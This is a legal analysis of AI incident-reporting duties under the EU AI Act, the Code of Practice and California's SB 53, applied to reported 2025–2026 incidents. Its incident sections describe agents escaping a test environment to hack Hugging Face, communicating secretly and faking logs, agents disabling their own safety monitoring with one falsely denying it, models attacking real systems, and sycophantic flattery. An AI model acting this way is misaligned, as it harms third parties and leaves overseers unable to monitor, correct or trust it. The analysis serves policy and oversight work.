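Online updates make the two-day limit more likely to apply because they can reach several countries at once. Suppose a vendor sends a retrained hiring tool to customers in Germany, Spain and Poland on the same morning, and the new version systematically rejects women. The vendor might have had 15 days to report a fault in one country, but could have only two days after a simultaneous release. A staged release that starts in one country reduces the harm and makes the two-day limit less likely to apply.

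Under Article 73, these periods start when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident, but the article doesn't explain when the deployer's knowledge counts. If a hospital discovers an incident on 1 March and tells the provider on 10 March, the 15-day period could end on 16 March or 25 March. The later date seems right when the provider reports, because it can't report an incident it doesn't know about. But a careful provider will work to the earlier date and require its customers, by contract, to tell it about incidents quickly.

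A provider may also disagree with an authority about what counts as awareness, for example if it knows that a patient was injured but does not yet suspect its software. Article 73 requires a report immediately once a link is reasonably likely, with 15 days as the outer limit, so a provider that waits until its investigation is finished risks missing the deadline. It can submit an incomplete report and complete it later.

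Under Article 26(5), a deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. Under the draft, "immediately" means within 24 hours. If the provider doesn't answer within 24 hours, the deployer takes over the provider's reporting duties.

### Who receives the report, and what happens next

The provider normally reports to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident occurred. If the provider doesn't know where that was, under the draft it reports to the authority where the deployer has its place of business. The July 2026 amendment created an exception in Article 75(1a) for systems that the AI Office supervises, chiefly those built by a model's own developer. Providers of these systems report to the AI Office, which passes the information to the authority in the country where the provider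 or its representative is based.

After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. The authority has seven days from receiving the report to take appropriate measures.

Article 73(6) complicates reversing a bad update. Before informing the authorities, a provider may not investigate in a way that alters the system and could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The European Commission proposes to read this broadly, so that software updates, configuration changes and overwritten training data could all count as alterations. But leaving a dangerous version running while waiting for a reply would be worse than changing it. The sensible order is to save an exact copy of the faulty version and its logs, tell the authority about the planned change, and then restore the old version, all on the same day if necessary.

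Under Article 73, providers of high-risk Annex III systems that already have equivalent reporting duties under another EU law must report only fundamental-rights infringements. The draft applies this to systems in electricity and water supply, which EU laws on critical services and cybersecurity already cover, and to some financial firms. A power company would report a blackout under those laws. It would also report under the AI Act if its system had chosen which districts to cut off using a stand-in for household income, and so discriminated against poorer areas.

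Article 73(10) sets the same limit for medical devices, so a patient's injury is reported under device law instead. The draft also lists machinery among the products fully subject to Article 73, but the draft predates the July amendment, which moved AI in machinery out of most of the Act's direct rules.

The amendment postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, but not Article 73, which has formally applied since 2 August 2026. In practice, the article covers no systems until the classification rules take effect in 2027 and 2028.

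### Systemic-risk models

Article 55(1)(c) already requires providers of systemic-risk models to keep track of, document and report relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. They must report "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, as appropriate, to national authorities.

The European Commission acknowledges that Article 3(49) defines a serious incident only for AI *systems*, and its draft guidance on Article 73 doesn't cover models. The Commission refers model providers to its July 2025 guidelines and to Commitment 9 of the Code of Practice. It issued a form for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, explains that filing a report is not an admission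 of wrongdoing.

The Code replaces "without undue delay" with fixed limits for an initial report. Signatories have two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. These periods run from when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough. The developer must update its report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, then submit a final report within 60 days of the resolution.

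The five-day category has no counterpart in Article 3(49). It includes cyberattacks involving the model, theft of its weights, and the model copying its own weights to an outside computer. A signatory to the Code would have to report such a breach even if nobody was hurt. A developer that hasn't signed could argue that a breach with no other consequences isn't a serious incident under the Act. Non-signatories also have no fixed deadline for reporting, although the AI Office could use the Code's periods to judge what delay is "undue".

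*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act covered OpenAI's incident at the model-sharing site Hugging Face in July 2026 but may not cover future ones.

### California's four critical safety incidents

SB 53 uses a different term, *critical safety incident*, and a much shorter list. The definitions on Counsel Stack contain four categories, only one of which can apply when nobody has been harmed.

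**Access to the weights.** An incident is reportable if someone accesses, changes or extracts a frontier model's weights without authorisation and this results in death or bodily injury. Theft alone isn't enough. If a criminal group steals a model in January and uses it in June to disable a hospital's equipment, injuring a patient, the theft becomes part of a reportable incident only when the patient is injured. By then the developer may have no way of knowing that the attackers used its model.

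One category of incident is **harm "resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk"**, which can be harm to property alone. A risk is catastrophic only if it meets the law's thresholds (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage) and involves the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evading the control of its developer or user; or acting without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or in what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

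It is unclear how much harm must occur. Suppose a model with no human oversight attacks a chemical plant and causes a leak that could have killed 200 people, but staff contain it and two people are injured. The developer could argue that the catastrophic risk never materialised. The state could reply that the risk was foreseeable and that the injuries resulted from it. The developer's reading fits the word "materialization" better, but under it the state would learn of a disaster only after it had happened.

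**Loss of control.** A developer must report loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury. One injured person is enough, and the injury needn't be serious. SB 53 doesn't define "loss of control", but the term would presumably include an agent that keeps operating machinery after its user has told it to stop. A model that follows its instructions and gives bad advice doesn't seem to fit. An agent that breaks into another company's servers without hurting anyone falls outside this category, even if its developer has completely lost control of it.

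The fourth category, **deception of the developer**, requires no death, injury or other harm. The model must use deceptive techniques against its frontier developer in a way that subverts the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk".

These conditions exclude a lot of alarming behaviour. A model that lies to a customer about whether it ran a test hasn't deceived its developer, unless the developer is the user. A model that openly disables a monitor because it took an instruction too literally may have subverted a control without deceiving anyone. Researchers don't have to report a model for hiding its actions in a test designed to see whether it would.

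The exception for evaluations covers only those designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour. If a model unexpectedly falsifies the log its developer uses to monitor it during a coding benchmark, the exception shouldn't apply, because the developer designed the benchmark to measure coding. The model doesn't need to be on the market either. The state's report form must include a question about whether the incident involved internal use, so the Legislature clearly expected some reports about models that only a developer's staff had used.

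The hardest requirement to apply is that the behaviour must materially increase catastrophic risk. A model that falsifies a log in a customer-service test might only have learned to get a better score. The same behaviour would be much more worrying in a model that can carry out long cyberattacks, because falsified logs might hide an attack from the developer. Two developers could see identical deception and reach different conclusions, and each would be the first to judge its own model.

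### California's deadlines and confidentiality

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it, according to the reporting section on Counsel Stack. If the developer discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must disclose it within 24 hours to an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency. The developer would be prudent to send Cal OES a report as well, since it is unclear under SB 53 whether the urgent disclosure replaces that report.

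"Discovering" raises much the same problem as awareness does in the EU. A developer may notice a falsified log on 1 May but not conclude until 20 May that it demonstrates greater catastrophic risk. If the 15 days run from the first discovery, the report is due on 16 May, before the analysis is finished. Counting from the conclusion moves the deadline to 4 June, and the developer could gain more time by analysing slowly. Reporting by the earlier date is safer, because the developer can amend its report if it learns more later.

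The state's form must include fields for the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies and a short, plain description. Members of the public can also report incidents. Cal OES must review developers' reports and may review those from the public. SB 53 encourages, but does not require, developers to report incidents involving foundation models below the frontier threshold.

A smaller frontier developer that stays silent would break the law without facing SB 53's civil penalties, which apply only to large ones.

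The reports are exempt from California's public records law. The attorney general or Cal OES may pass them to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety.

From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must send the Legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymised and combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. Anonymity may be hard to preserve because there are only a handful of frontier developers. If there were just two or three incidents, Cal OES might have to leave out the details that would make the report useful.

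| | EU: high-risk systems | EU: systemic-risk models, under the Code | California: frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A listed serious harm that the system directly or indirectly caused | The same harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches | One of four critical safety incidents |
| Usual deadline | 15 days from awareness | 15 days from awareness of the model's involvement | 15 days from discovery |
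| Shorter deadlines | 10 days for a death; 2 days for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | 10 days for a death; 5 days for a cybersecurity breach; 2 days for critical infrastructure | 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury |
| Recipient | National authority, or the AI Office for systems it supervises | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | Cal OES; an appropriate authority for the 24-hour disclosure |
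| Follow-up | A complete report if the first was incomplete, with no fixed date | Updates every four weeks; a final report within 60 days of resolution | An amended report, if the developer chooses |

### A faulty update to a medical assistant

In this hypothetical example, a software vendor sells European hospitals an assistant that recommends drug doses. The assistant is a medical device and runs on a Californian developer's model, which is both a systemic-risk model in the EU and a frontier model under SB 53. The developer has signed the Code of Practice. The example is set in September 2028, when all the EU's high-risk rules are due to apply, and assumes that neither law has changed.

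- **4 September:** The vendor switches the assistant to a new version of the model.
- **11 September:** The assistant confuses two units and recommends ten times the correct dose of a blood thinner. A doctor accepts the recommendation, and the patient has a severe bleed and spends an extra week in hospital.
- **12 September:** The hospital suspects the assistant and tells the vendor.
- **14 September:** The vendor reproduces the error and tells the model's developer.

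The patient's injury is serious harm to health, and the assistant caused it indirectly. But because the assistant is a medical device, the vendor reports the injury under the EU's Medical Device Regulation instead of Article 73. Like Article 73, the regulation requires an immediate report once a causal link is reasonably possible. The limit is usually 15 days, but 10 for a death or an unanticipated serious deterioration in someone's health. The bleed probably counts as such a deterioration, so the last possible date is 22 September. The vendor shouldn't wait that long, since it reproduced the error on the 14th.

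The model's developer has a separate duty, because the exception for medical devices applies to Article 73, not Article 55. Under the Code, the developer must send the AI Office an initial report by 29 September, 15 days after it learned that its model was involved. If the patient dies on 18 September, the 10-day limit applies instead and the report is due by 24 September. The duty seems to apply even if a confusion of units has nothing to do with systemic risk, because Article 55(1)(c) covers "serious incidents" without limiting them to those that arise from a systemic risk.

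In California, nobody has to report the dosing error. The vendor isn't a frontier developer, so SB 53 doesn't apply to it. The law does cover the model's developer, but nobody tampered with the weights, and the model followed its instructions and didn't deceive its developer. The error isn't a catastrophic risk either, and wouldn't be even if it killed 60 patients in one day, because the model didn't help with a weapon, commit a crime autonomously or escape control.

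If the new version gave dangerous doses mainly to patients of one ethnic group, in every hospital that used it, the vendor might have to report a fundamental-rights infringement under Article 73 of the AI Act as well as the injuries under device law. That report could be due within two days if the fault had the same effect in three countries at the same time.

Or suppose the developer discovers on 20 September that the model had been falsifying the records the developer's monitoring system reads, to hide the errors. If the deception demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk, the developer must report it to Cal OES as a critical safety incident by 5 October, whether or not a patient was harmed. Falsified records given only to the hospital wouldn't count, because the hospital isn't the frontier developer.

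### Should near misses count?

If a nurse had noticed the tenfold dose and stopped it, the patient would have been unharmed and there would have been no serious incident to report under Article 3(49), even though the update had the same fault. The European Commission's draft explains that the OECD calls an event that could have caused harm an "AI hazard". Under the Code of Practice, a near miss can require a developer to update its Model Report, but the Code's incident deadlines depend on actual harm or a security breach.

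By contrast, *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) includes near misses in its definition of an incident. It lists uses for incident reports such as finding new risks, checking whether safeguards work and helping insurers to price risk. Near misses can serve all of these purposes, and they are usually much more common than injuries, so authorities would have more to learn from. But if every wrong dose that a nurse caught produced a report, reports of serious incidents would be harder to find. Requiring reports only of near misses that could have killed someone, or that involved a model evading its controls, would keep the number manageable.

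California is moving in that direction. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, published in November 2026, calls on the state to ensure that government receives enough information about serious incidents. It also lists triage, or how officials sort incident reports by urgency, among the choices that will shape California's oversight for years. Triage will matter more if the state widens the duty, because Cal OES will have to separate a few dangerous cases from many minor ones.

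Eight days later, the state government recommended expanding incident reporting and giving itself the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). In December, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced Assembly Bill 1, which would lower the threshold for catastrophic risk from 50 deaths or serious injuries to one. It would also require companies to disclose loss-of-control incidents (Lost Coast Outpost, *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?*, 2026). The bill can't advance until the Legislature returns in January.

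Requiring disclosure of loss-of-control incidents would probably make more difference than lowering the number. If the bill changed only the number, one patient's death from a wrong dose would still fall outside the definition, because the model would not have behaved in any of the three required ways. A duty to report loss of control even when no one is injured would cover agents that break into outside systems, which SB 53 mostly does not cover today.

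### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act is close to SB 53 but has a shorter reporting deadline. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office announced that developers would have 72 hours to report after determining that an incident had occurred, compared with California's 15 days from discovery. According to the IAPP, a professional association, an amendment signed in March 2026 brought the rest of the law largely into line with California's. In Illinois, a bill that borrowed from both laws was awaiting Governor JB Pritzker's signature in June 2026, according to Fortune (2026). It also requires developers of large models to have protocols for preventing catastrophes. A developer can't assume that one report will satisfy every state, because SB 53 lets Cal OES accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule but has no such provision for reports to other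 states. A developer operating in both California and New York should therefore plan around the 72-hour deadline.

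## Which known AI incidents would these laws have caught?

Neither law clearly required a report for most of the best-known cases of AI misbehaviour. Two cases from 2025 happened before the relevant duties began. SB 53 was in force when the 2026 cases happened, but its reporting rules depend mostly on death, injury or catastrophe, and the known harm was to computer systems and data. The EU's Code of Practice covers more cases because it treats a serious cyberattack as reportable even if nobody is hurt.

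OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face appears to be the only one of these cases in which California officials have said publicly whether SB 53 applied. For the others, the answer depends on the wording of the laws, which an authority or a court could read differently.

### GPT-4o starts flattering its users

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version praised users excessively and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI rewrote the system prompt two days later to limit the damage, and on 28 April it began restoring the previous version.

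In a post that May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI blamed several training changes that had each looked helpful alone. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened the main signal that limited flattery.

An update therefore caused the problem, but neither law imposed any duty in April 2025. The EU's general-purpose duties began in August 2025, and SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Even today, the same update to GPT-4o might not trigger duties under either law. Older models have until August 2027 to comply in the EU, and GPT-4o may never have been a frontier model in California, since the research group Epoch AI estimated its training compute at between 10^25 and 10^26 operations.

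For a newer model covered by both laws, the EU's test is stricter. A marked rise in flattery changes a model's propensities and is relevant to harmful manipulation, a risk that signatories of the Code must assess. It could therefore require a full assessment before release. In California, the developer could reasonably decide that the model was not "substantially modified", because its intended uses, output types and catastrophic risks would be the same as before.

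The case also shows that a developer can misjudge an update in good faith. OpenAI didn't announce the change in advance because it expected the effect to be fairly subtle. Its automated evaluations and A/B tests looked good, although some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. A rule that lets developers decide which updates are substantial would have failed here, because OpenAI noticed the size of the change only after release.

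Flattery isn't an incident in itself under either law. In the EU, it could lead to one if a model encouraged a user's delusions and the user became seriously ill. At least eight US states are suing OpenAI over similar harms, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). The states claim that ChatGPT pretends to be agreeable and compassionate, encourages paranoia and coaches people to kill themselves. Even if a chatbot's encouragement were proven to have caused a death, the developer probably wouldn't have to report it under SB 53, because the chatbot wouldn't have escaped anyone's control or deceived its developer.

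### Grok's changed instructions

In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on the social network X. xAI said that someone had changed the bot's system prompt without authorisation. In July, Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. xAI apologised and blamed an update to the software around the model, which had given Grok outdated instructions for 16 hours, including one not to worry about offending people. The company said this update was independent of the underlying language model.

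Both incidents happened before the EU's duties for general-purpose models took effect, the second by less than a month. If they happened now, xAI's explanation for the July incident would also be its best defence in California, because the reporting duty there applies to a modified *model*. The state could reply that SB 53 defines a model broadly enough to include the prompt. Even then, most of a transparency report would have remained accurate after the changes, so xAI probably would not have needed a new one.

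The Code of Practice, whose safety chapter xAI has signed, handles such changes better because a new prompt can make a Model Report outdated. The May incident might matter more here than the July one, even though its posts were milder. If one person could rewrite Grok's instructions without approval, any safety argument that relied on those instructions was weaker than xAI had believed.

It is less clear whether xAI would have had to report the posts themselves. Hateful messages to a very large audience might infringe fundamental rights, but xAI could argue that the relevant EU obligations apply to X as a platform, not to the model. SB 53 wouldn't require a report. Its category for unauthorised changes covers only a model's weights, so it would not apply to a tampered prompt even if someone were injured.

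### The hack of Hugging Face

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents it was testing had escaped an isolated environment and hacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported in September that the agents were in effect trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. About 1,200 of them found a message board that agents were using to communicate secretly, and 700 joined the attack. Some also faked parts of their activity logs, according to METR's independent investigation.

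OpenAI was testing the models internally, so SB 53 didn't require a transparency report for them, though it could still have required an incident report. On 10 August, Jonathan Snow of Cal OES told a legislative hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. An agency spokesperson later told Mission Local that SB 53 isn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

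Snow's conclusion is easy to accept for the categories that require harm, since nobody appears to have been injured. It is harder to accept for the fourth category, deception of the developer, because faked logs are deceptive and interfere with monitoring. The exception for evaluations doesn't seem to apply, because OpenAI designed this test to measure hacking skill, not deception.

The remaining requirement is that the deception demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. Hundreds of agents that coordinate an attack on another company and falsify records seem like fairly good evidence of such a risk, but stealing test answers is far from a catastrophe as SB 53 defines it. Snow also spoke before METR and Redwood Research published their findings in late August, so Cal OES may not have considered the faked logs. In December, the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE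 Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) still described it as unclear whether the hack had met the threshold.

The answer under EU rules is somewhat clearer. A cyberattack on another company fits the Code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches, which signatories such as OpenAI must report within five days. The main doubt is whether this duty covers an unreleased model. The European Commission treats a model's lifecycle as starting with pretraining, which suggests that the duty does cover an unreleased model, at least if it shares its pretraining with one already on the EU market. The duty existed in July, but the AI Office could not impose fines until 2 August.

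On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the hack under other laws. He alleges that the company's practices are a public nuisance and its safety promises are deceptive, and he wants a court to make it change those practices and give up any profits from them. Boone mentions no claim under SB 53. OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has found.

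### The Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government didn't learn of it until September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

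OpenAI doesn't appear to have blamed a model update, so nothing suggests the breach followed a change that required a new report. The breach also seems to fall outside SB 53's loss-of-control category, since nobody appears to have been injured.

OpenAI probably had to report the breach under the Code within five days of learning that its model was involved, though the same doubt about unreleased models applies. The Code's cybersecurity category doesn't require the victim to be in Europe. By contrast, exposing Australian patients' records wouldn't normally count as an infringement of fundamental rights under Article 3(49), because that part of the definition concerns obligations under EU law.

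Even a prompt report would not necessarily have reached Australia. Under the Code, reports go only to authorities in the EU, and SB 53 doesn't mention sharing them with foreign governments. Neither rule requires a developer to notify the organisation attacked by its model. If the main complaint is that Australia waited three months to be told, a wider definition of an incident would solve only part of the problem.

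### Claude models in real systems

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The instructions described the targets as simulated, but a configuration error had connected the test environment to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

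Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* in September. It judged the models' behaviour misaligned because they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

The immediate cause was a mistake in the set-up of the tests, not an update. California doesn't require a transparency report for an internal test. In the EU, the incident could still affect a Model Report. If Anthropic's safety argument depended on the assumption that its models could reach only simulated targets during testing, the intrusions would disprove it, and the company would have reason to update the report even though the models hadn't changed. The Hugging Face hack involved similar models, so it might already have prompted Anthropic to check that assumption.

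Mission Local reports that SB 53 didn't cover the Anthropic incidents, or similar ones at Meta. The law's wording supports this for the Claude cases, which involved neither the concealment required by the deception category nor the injury required by the loss-of-control category. Even if someone had been hurt, Anthropic could have argued that the models were following an instruction to attack and had been given real targets. The Code's category of cybersecurity breaches doesn't depend on what a model was told, so the intrusions were probably reportable in the EU.

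### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

In October 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which its agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* that the company said the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence but admitted it had no satisfying explanation.

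These cases are the closest match to SB 53's deception category, and the two agents come out differently:

| Requirement | Agent that made no false denial | Agent that falsely denied it |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive techniques against the developer | No sign of any | Yes |
| Use of them to subvert controls or monitoring | No, since it used no deception | Arguable, since the lie came afterwards |
| Outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour | Yes | Yes |
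| Materially increased catastrophic risk | Doesn't matter without deception | Disputed |

The second requirement under SB 53 is that the model uses deception "to subvert the controls or monitoring" of its developer. OpenAI could argue that the lie does not meet this requirement, because the agent had already weakened the monitoring without deception and lied only to cover it up. But if staff believed the denial and left the monitoring weakened, the lie would have kept the monitoring from working. This reading makes more sense, because a developer that believes such a lie loses its chance to fix the problem.

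If OpenAI's "benign" explanation is right and the agent was only too determined to finish a task, the company could say that the episode didn't meet the last requirement because it revealed no greater danger of catastrophe. But a developer that can't explain a behaviour can't easily rule that danger out. A careful developer would have reported the second case to Cal OES and explained its doubts.

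OpenAI may have filed a report, but the reports are confidential, so outsiders can't tell. The developer also makes the first judgement about its own model, as in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. Bonta's lawsuit cites the monitoring disclosure, but his office doesn't appear to have said whether SB 53 required a report. The office continues to monitor developers' compliance with the law, according to White in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*.

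Neither agent's behaviour shows that OpenAI had substantially modified a model. If later tests showed that an update had made agents more likely to interfere with monitoring, the company would have to consider filing new reports under both the Code and SB 53.

### Was the law too narrow?

The gap in SB 53 comes partly from late changes to the bill. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists amendments that limited some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm" and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that technology industry lobbying had weakened the law.

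State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 53 and SB 1047, a stricter bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. He told Mission Local that the Hugging Face hack "would have been covered by SB 1047 had it been signed into law". He is probably right, because SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours when a model acted autonomously, other than at a user's request, and demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. A report would have been due even if no one had been hurt, though OpenAI could have disputed how much the risk had increased.

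The narrower law has a reasonable defence. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, written before the 2026 incidents, praises SB 53 for relying on disclosure and for basing rules on demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical ones. It warns that companies will file routine paperwork, such as quarterly risk summaries when nothing has changed, and that the volume will hide the risks that matter. Cal OES would face the same problem if it received a report every time an agent ignored an instruction, and could miss the one that points to a catastrophe.

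That worry is a good reason to exclude trivial misbehaviour, but not the cases from 2026. Companies have disclosed dozens of loss-of-control incidents in recent months, according to Lost Coast Outpost, and a state agency can read that many reports. The point about demonstrated risks also supports a wider law now, because the risk of agents breaking into other companies' systems is no longer hypothetical.

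The public learned about the Hugging Face hack without the law because OpenAI disclosed it, in more detail than a confidential report to Cal OES would have given the public. But OpenAI also set the limits of the outside investigation. The investigators had 18 days and agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how effectively it had responded. A legal duty would give the state a report even from a company that preferred to disclose nothing.

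### OpenAI's request and the governor's plan

In August 2026, OpenAI became the first major AI developer to ask California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. Its proposal would require developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

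This definition fits the Hugging Face hack well but excludes an agent that disables its own developer's monitoring, because that involves no third party. OpenAI did separately ask for stronger protection against models that get around internal controls.

The state's own plan is broader. In September, Governor Newsom ordered a review of the state's AI safety laws (*Executive Order N-9-26*, 2026). The resulting report, published on 18 November, recommends baseline safety standards set by the state and independent testing during training, development and deployment. It also recommends expanding incident reporting, requiring verified shutdown procedures and letting the state cap recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to design its own successors.

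These recommendations are not law. As of 9 December 2026, Newsom was planning another executive order to begin the administrative work before the Legislature passes any bills. He is in his final weeks in office, so Governor-elect Xavier Becerra will probably decide whether to sign or veto the bills.

### Assembly Bill 1

AB 1, which Bauer-Kahan introduced on 7 December, would change the definitions the most. Her office says its wider reporting duty would cover the loss-of-control incidents of summer 2026. Developers would have 24 hours to report instead of 15 days, and one hour if lives were at imminent risk.

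The bill's lower threshold for catastrophic risk would also affect the deception category, which uses the same definition. OpenAI would only have to ask whether the false denial revealed a greater risk of one death or serious injury, rather than mass casualties, in the ways the law covers. According to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), AB 1 would also treat recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk. An agent that hides from its monitors while doing AI research could be reportable for that reason too.

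No authority has applied the EU Code or the two proposals to these cases. On their wording, and on the descriptions that OpenAI and Bauer-Kahan's office have given, they would probably count as follows:

| Case | SB 53 today | EU Code of Practice | OpenAI's definition | AB 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery | No | Only if it caused a listed harm | No | Probably not |
| Grok's posts | No | Possibly, as a rights infringement | No | Probably not |
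| Hugging Face hack | No, according to Cal OES, but arguable | Probably | Yes | Yes, according to Bauer-Kahan's office |
| Medicare breach | No | Probably | Probably | Probably |
| Claude intrusions | No | Probably | Probably | Probably |
| Weakened monitoring and a false denial | Arguable | Probably not, but may affect the Model Report | No | More likely than today |

AB 1 would also change which developers the law covers. Mowshowitz reports that it would lower the compute threshold for a frontier model to 10^25 operations, the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The bill would define a large frontier developer as one that spends more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development, whatever its revenue, so well-funded start-ups with few sales would have the same duties as established companies.

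The lower compute threshold would bring more updates under SB 53's rule on modified models, even if the rule stayed the same. If Epoch AI's estimate is right, GPT-4o would have been a frontier model under AB 1. The summary from the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says developers would have to assess frontier models for catastrophic risk before internal use and before release. It doesn't mention a definition of "substantially modified", so it leaves open how large an update would have to be to require another assessment.

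### The other bills

Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on the same day. Under the bill, developers would publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing power between research, risk reduction and serving customers. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) adds that Cal OES could limit the computing power that developers spend on frontier research and delay the internal use of models that automate that research. Mowshowitz also lists catastrophic risk and critical safety incidents as subjects of the bill.

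A delay before internal use would directly affect updates. A developer that now gives its researchers an improved coding agent the day training ends might have to wait, even if it never planned to release that version publicly.

Two other bills concern frontier AI. SB 11 would impose a moratorium, and Mowshowitz believes SB 13 would build on AB 1. All four bills were at the introduction stage on 9 December 2026, and the legislative session begins in earnest on 4 January 2027. Bonta sponsors AB 1 and SB 27, and Wiener supports amending SB 53.

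The federal draft that would block state laws on model development could conflict with several of these proposals, but no member of Congress has introduced it. Until a new law takes effect, a developer whose agent breaks into another company's systems must apply SB 53's existing four categories.

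## What records should exist after a model's behaviour changes?

Under both laws, the developer is the first to judge whether its own update creates new duties. An authority reviewing that judgement a year later depends on what the developer wrote down at the time.

A developer can label each record in its file by the reason for keeping it. *Law* means a statute requires the record or the action it documents. *Code* means the developer promised it by signing the EU's Code of Practice. *Likely request* means no rule names the record, but an authority would probably ask for it. *Good practice* covers everything else.

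### The file on a high-risk system

The main record for a high-risk system is its technical documentation. Under Article 11 of the EU AI Act, as Osborne Clarke reproduces it, the provider must write this before launch and keep it up to date. The European Commission's *Annex IV*, an official copy of the annex, lists the minimum contents. Several of them matter for updates:

- the system's version and how it relates to earlier versions
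- the computing resources used to develop, train and test the system
- test logs, and test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed
- expected accuracy, both overall and for specific groups of people
- the "relevant changes" that the provider has made during the system's life

The Act doesn't define "relevant". The word must cover more than substantial modifications, because each of those already leads to a new conformity assessment. A provider should therefore list smaller changes too, such as planned, routine retraining.

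Annex IV requires providers to describe each change, but not to explain why they decided it wasn't a substantial modification. Article 17 does require written procedures for managing modifications. If an authority finds a documented change but no new assessment, it will want to know how the provider applied those procedures and will likely ask for the reasons behind the decision. Article 21 lets the authority demand everything necessary to demonstrate that the system complies.

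The provider must keep the documentation for 10 years after the system goes on the market. On a literal reading, that period starts at launch and does not restart with each update. A vendor that launches a hiring tool in January 2028 and retrains it in November 2037 could discard the record of the retraining two months later. Counting 10 years from the release of each version is good practice.

### Logs and monitoring after sale

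Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify situations that could make the system dangerous or result in a substantial modification. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, this duty takes effect at the same time as the other main high-risk rules.

Logs are more useful for identifying changes made by others than a provider's own retraining, which it already knows about. For example, an employer might move the shortlist cut-off, or a supplier might replace the model behind an API. For most systems, the Act doesn't specify what each log entry must contain, but an entry is of little use without the model version, prompt version and settings. If a hiring tool's logs show 10,000 rankings but not which version produced them, nobody can tell whether the rankings changed with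 the update.

The appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping* suggests logging inputs, outputs, times, expected outputs and any changes users make. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 paper, argues that the usual technical logs miss failures in how people and AI work together, for example when nobody is sure who should check a result. In a hiring dispute, it matters whether the recruiter read the CVs or just accepted the tool's ranking. Recording that is good practice and may help establish whether the tool caused the harm.

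Providers must keep documentation for ten years, but the logs they control only for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. If an employer notices in month eight that a tool has been rejecting older applicants, the logs from the first weeks may be gone. A provider could keep a small sample for longer, with names removed, if data protection law allows it.

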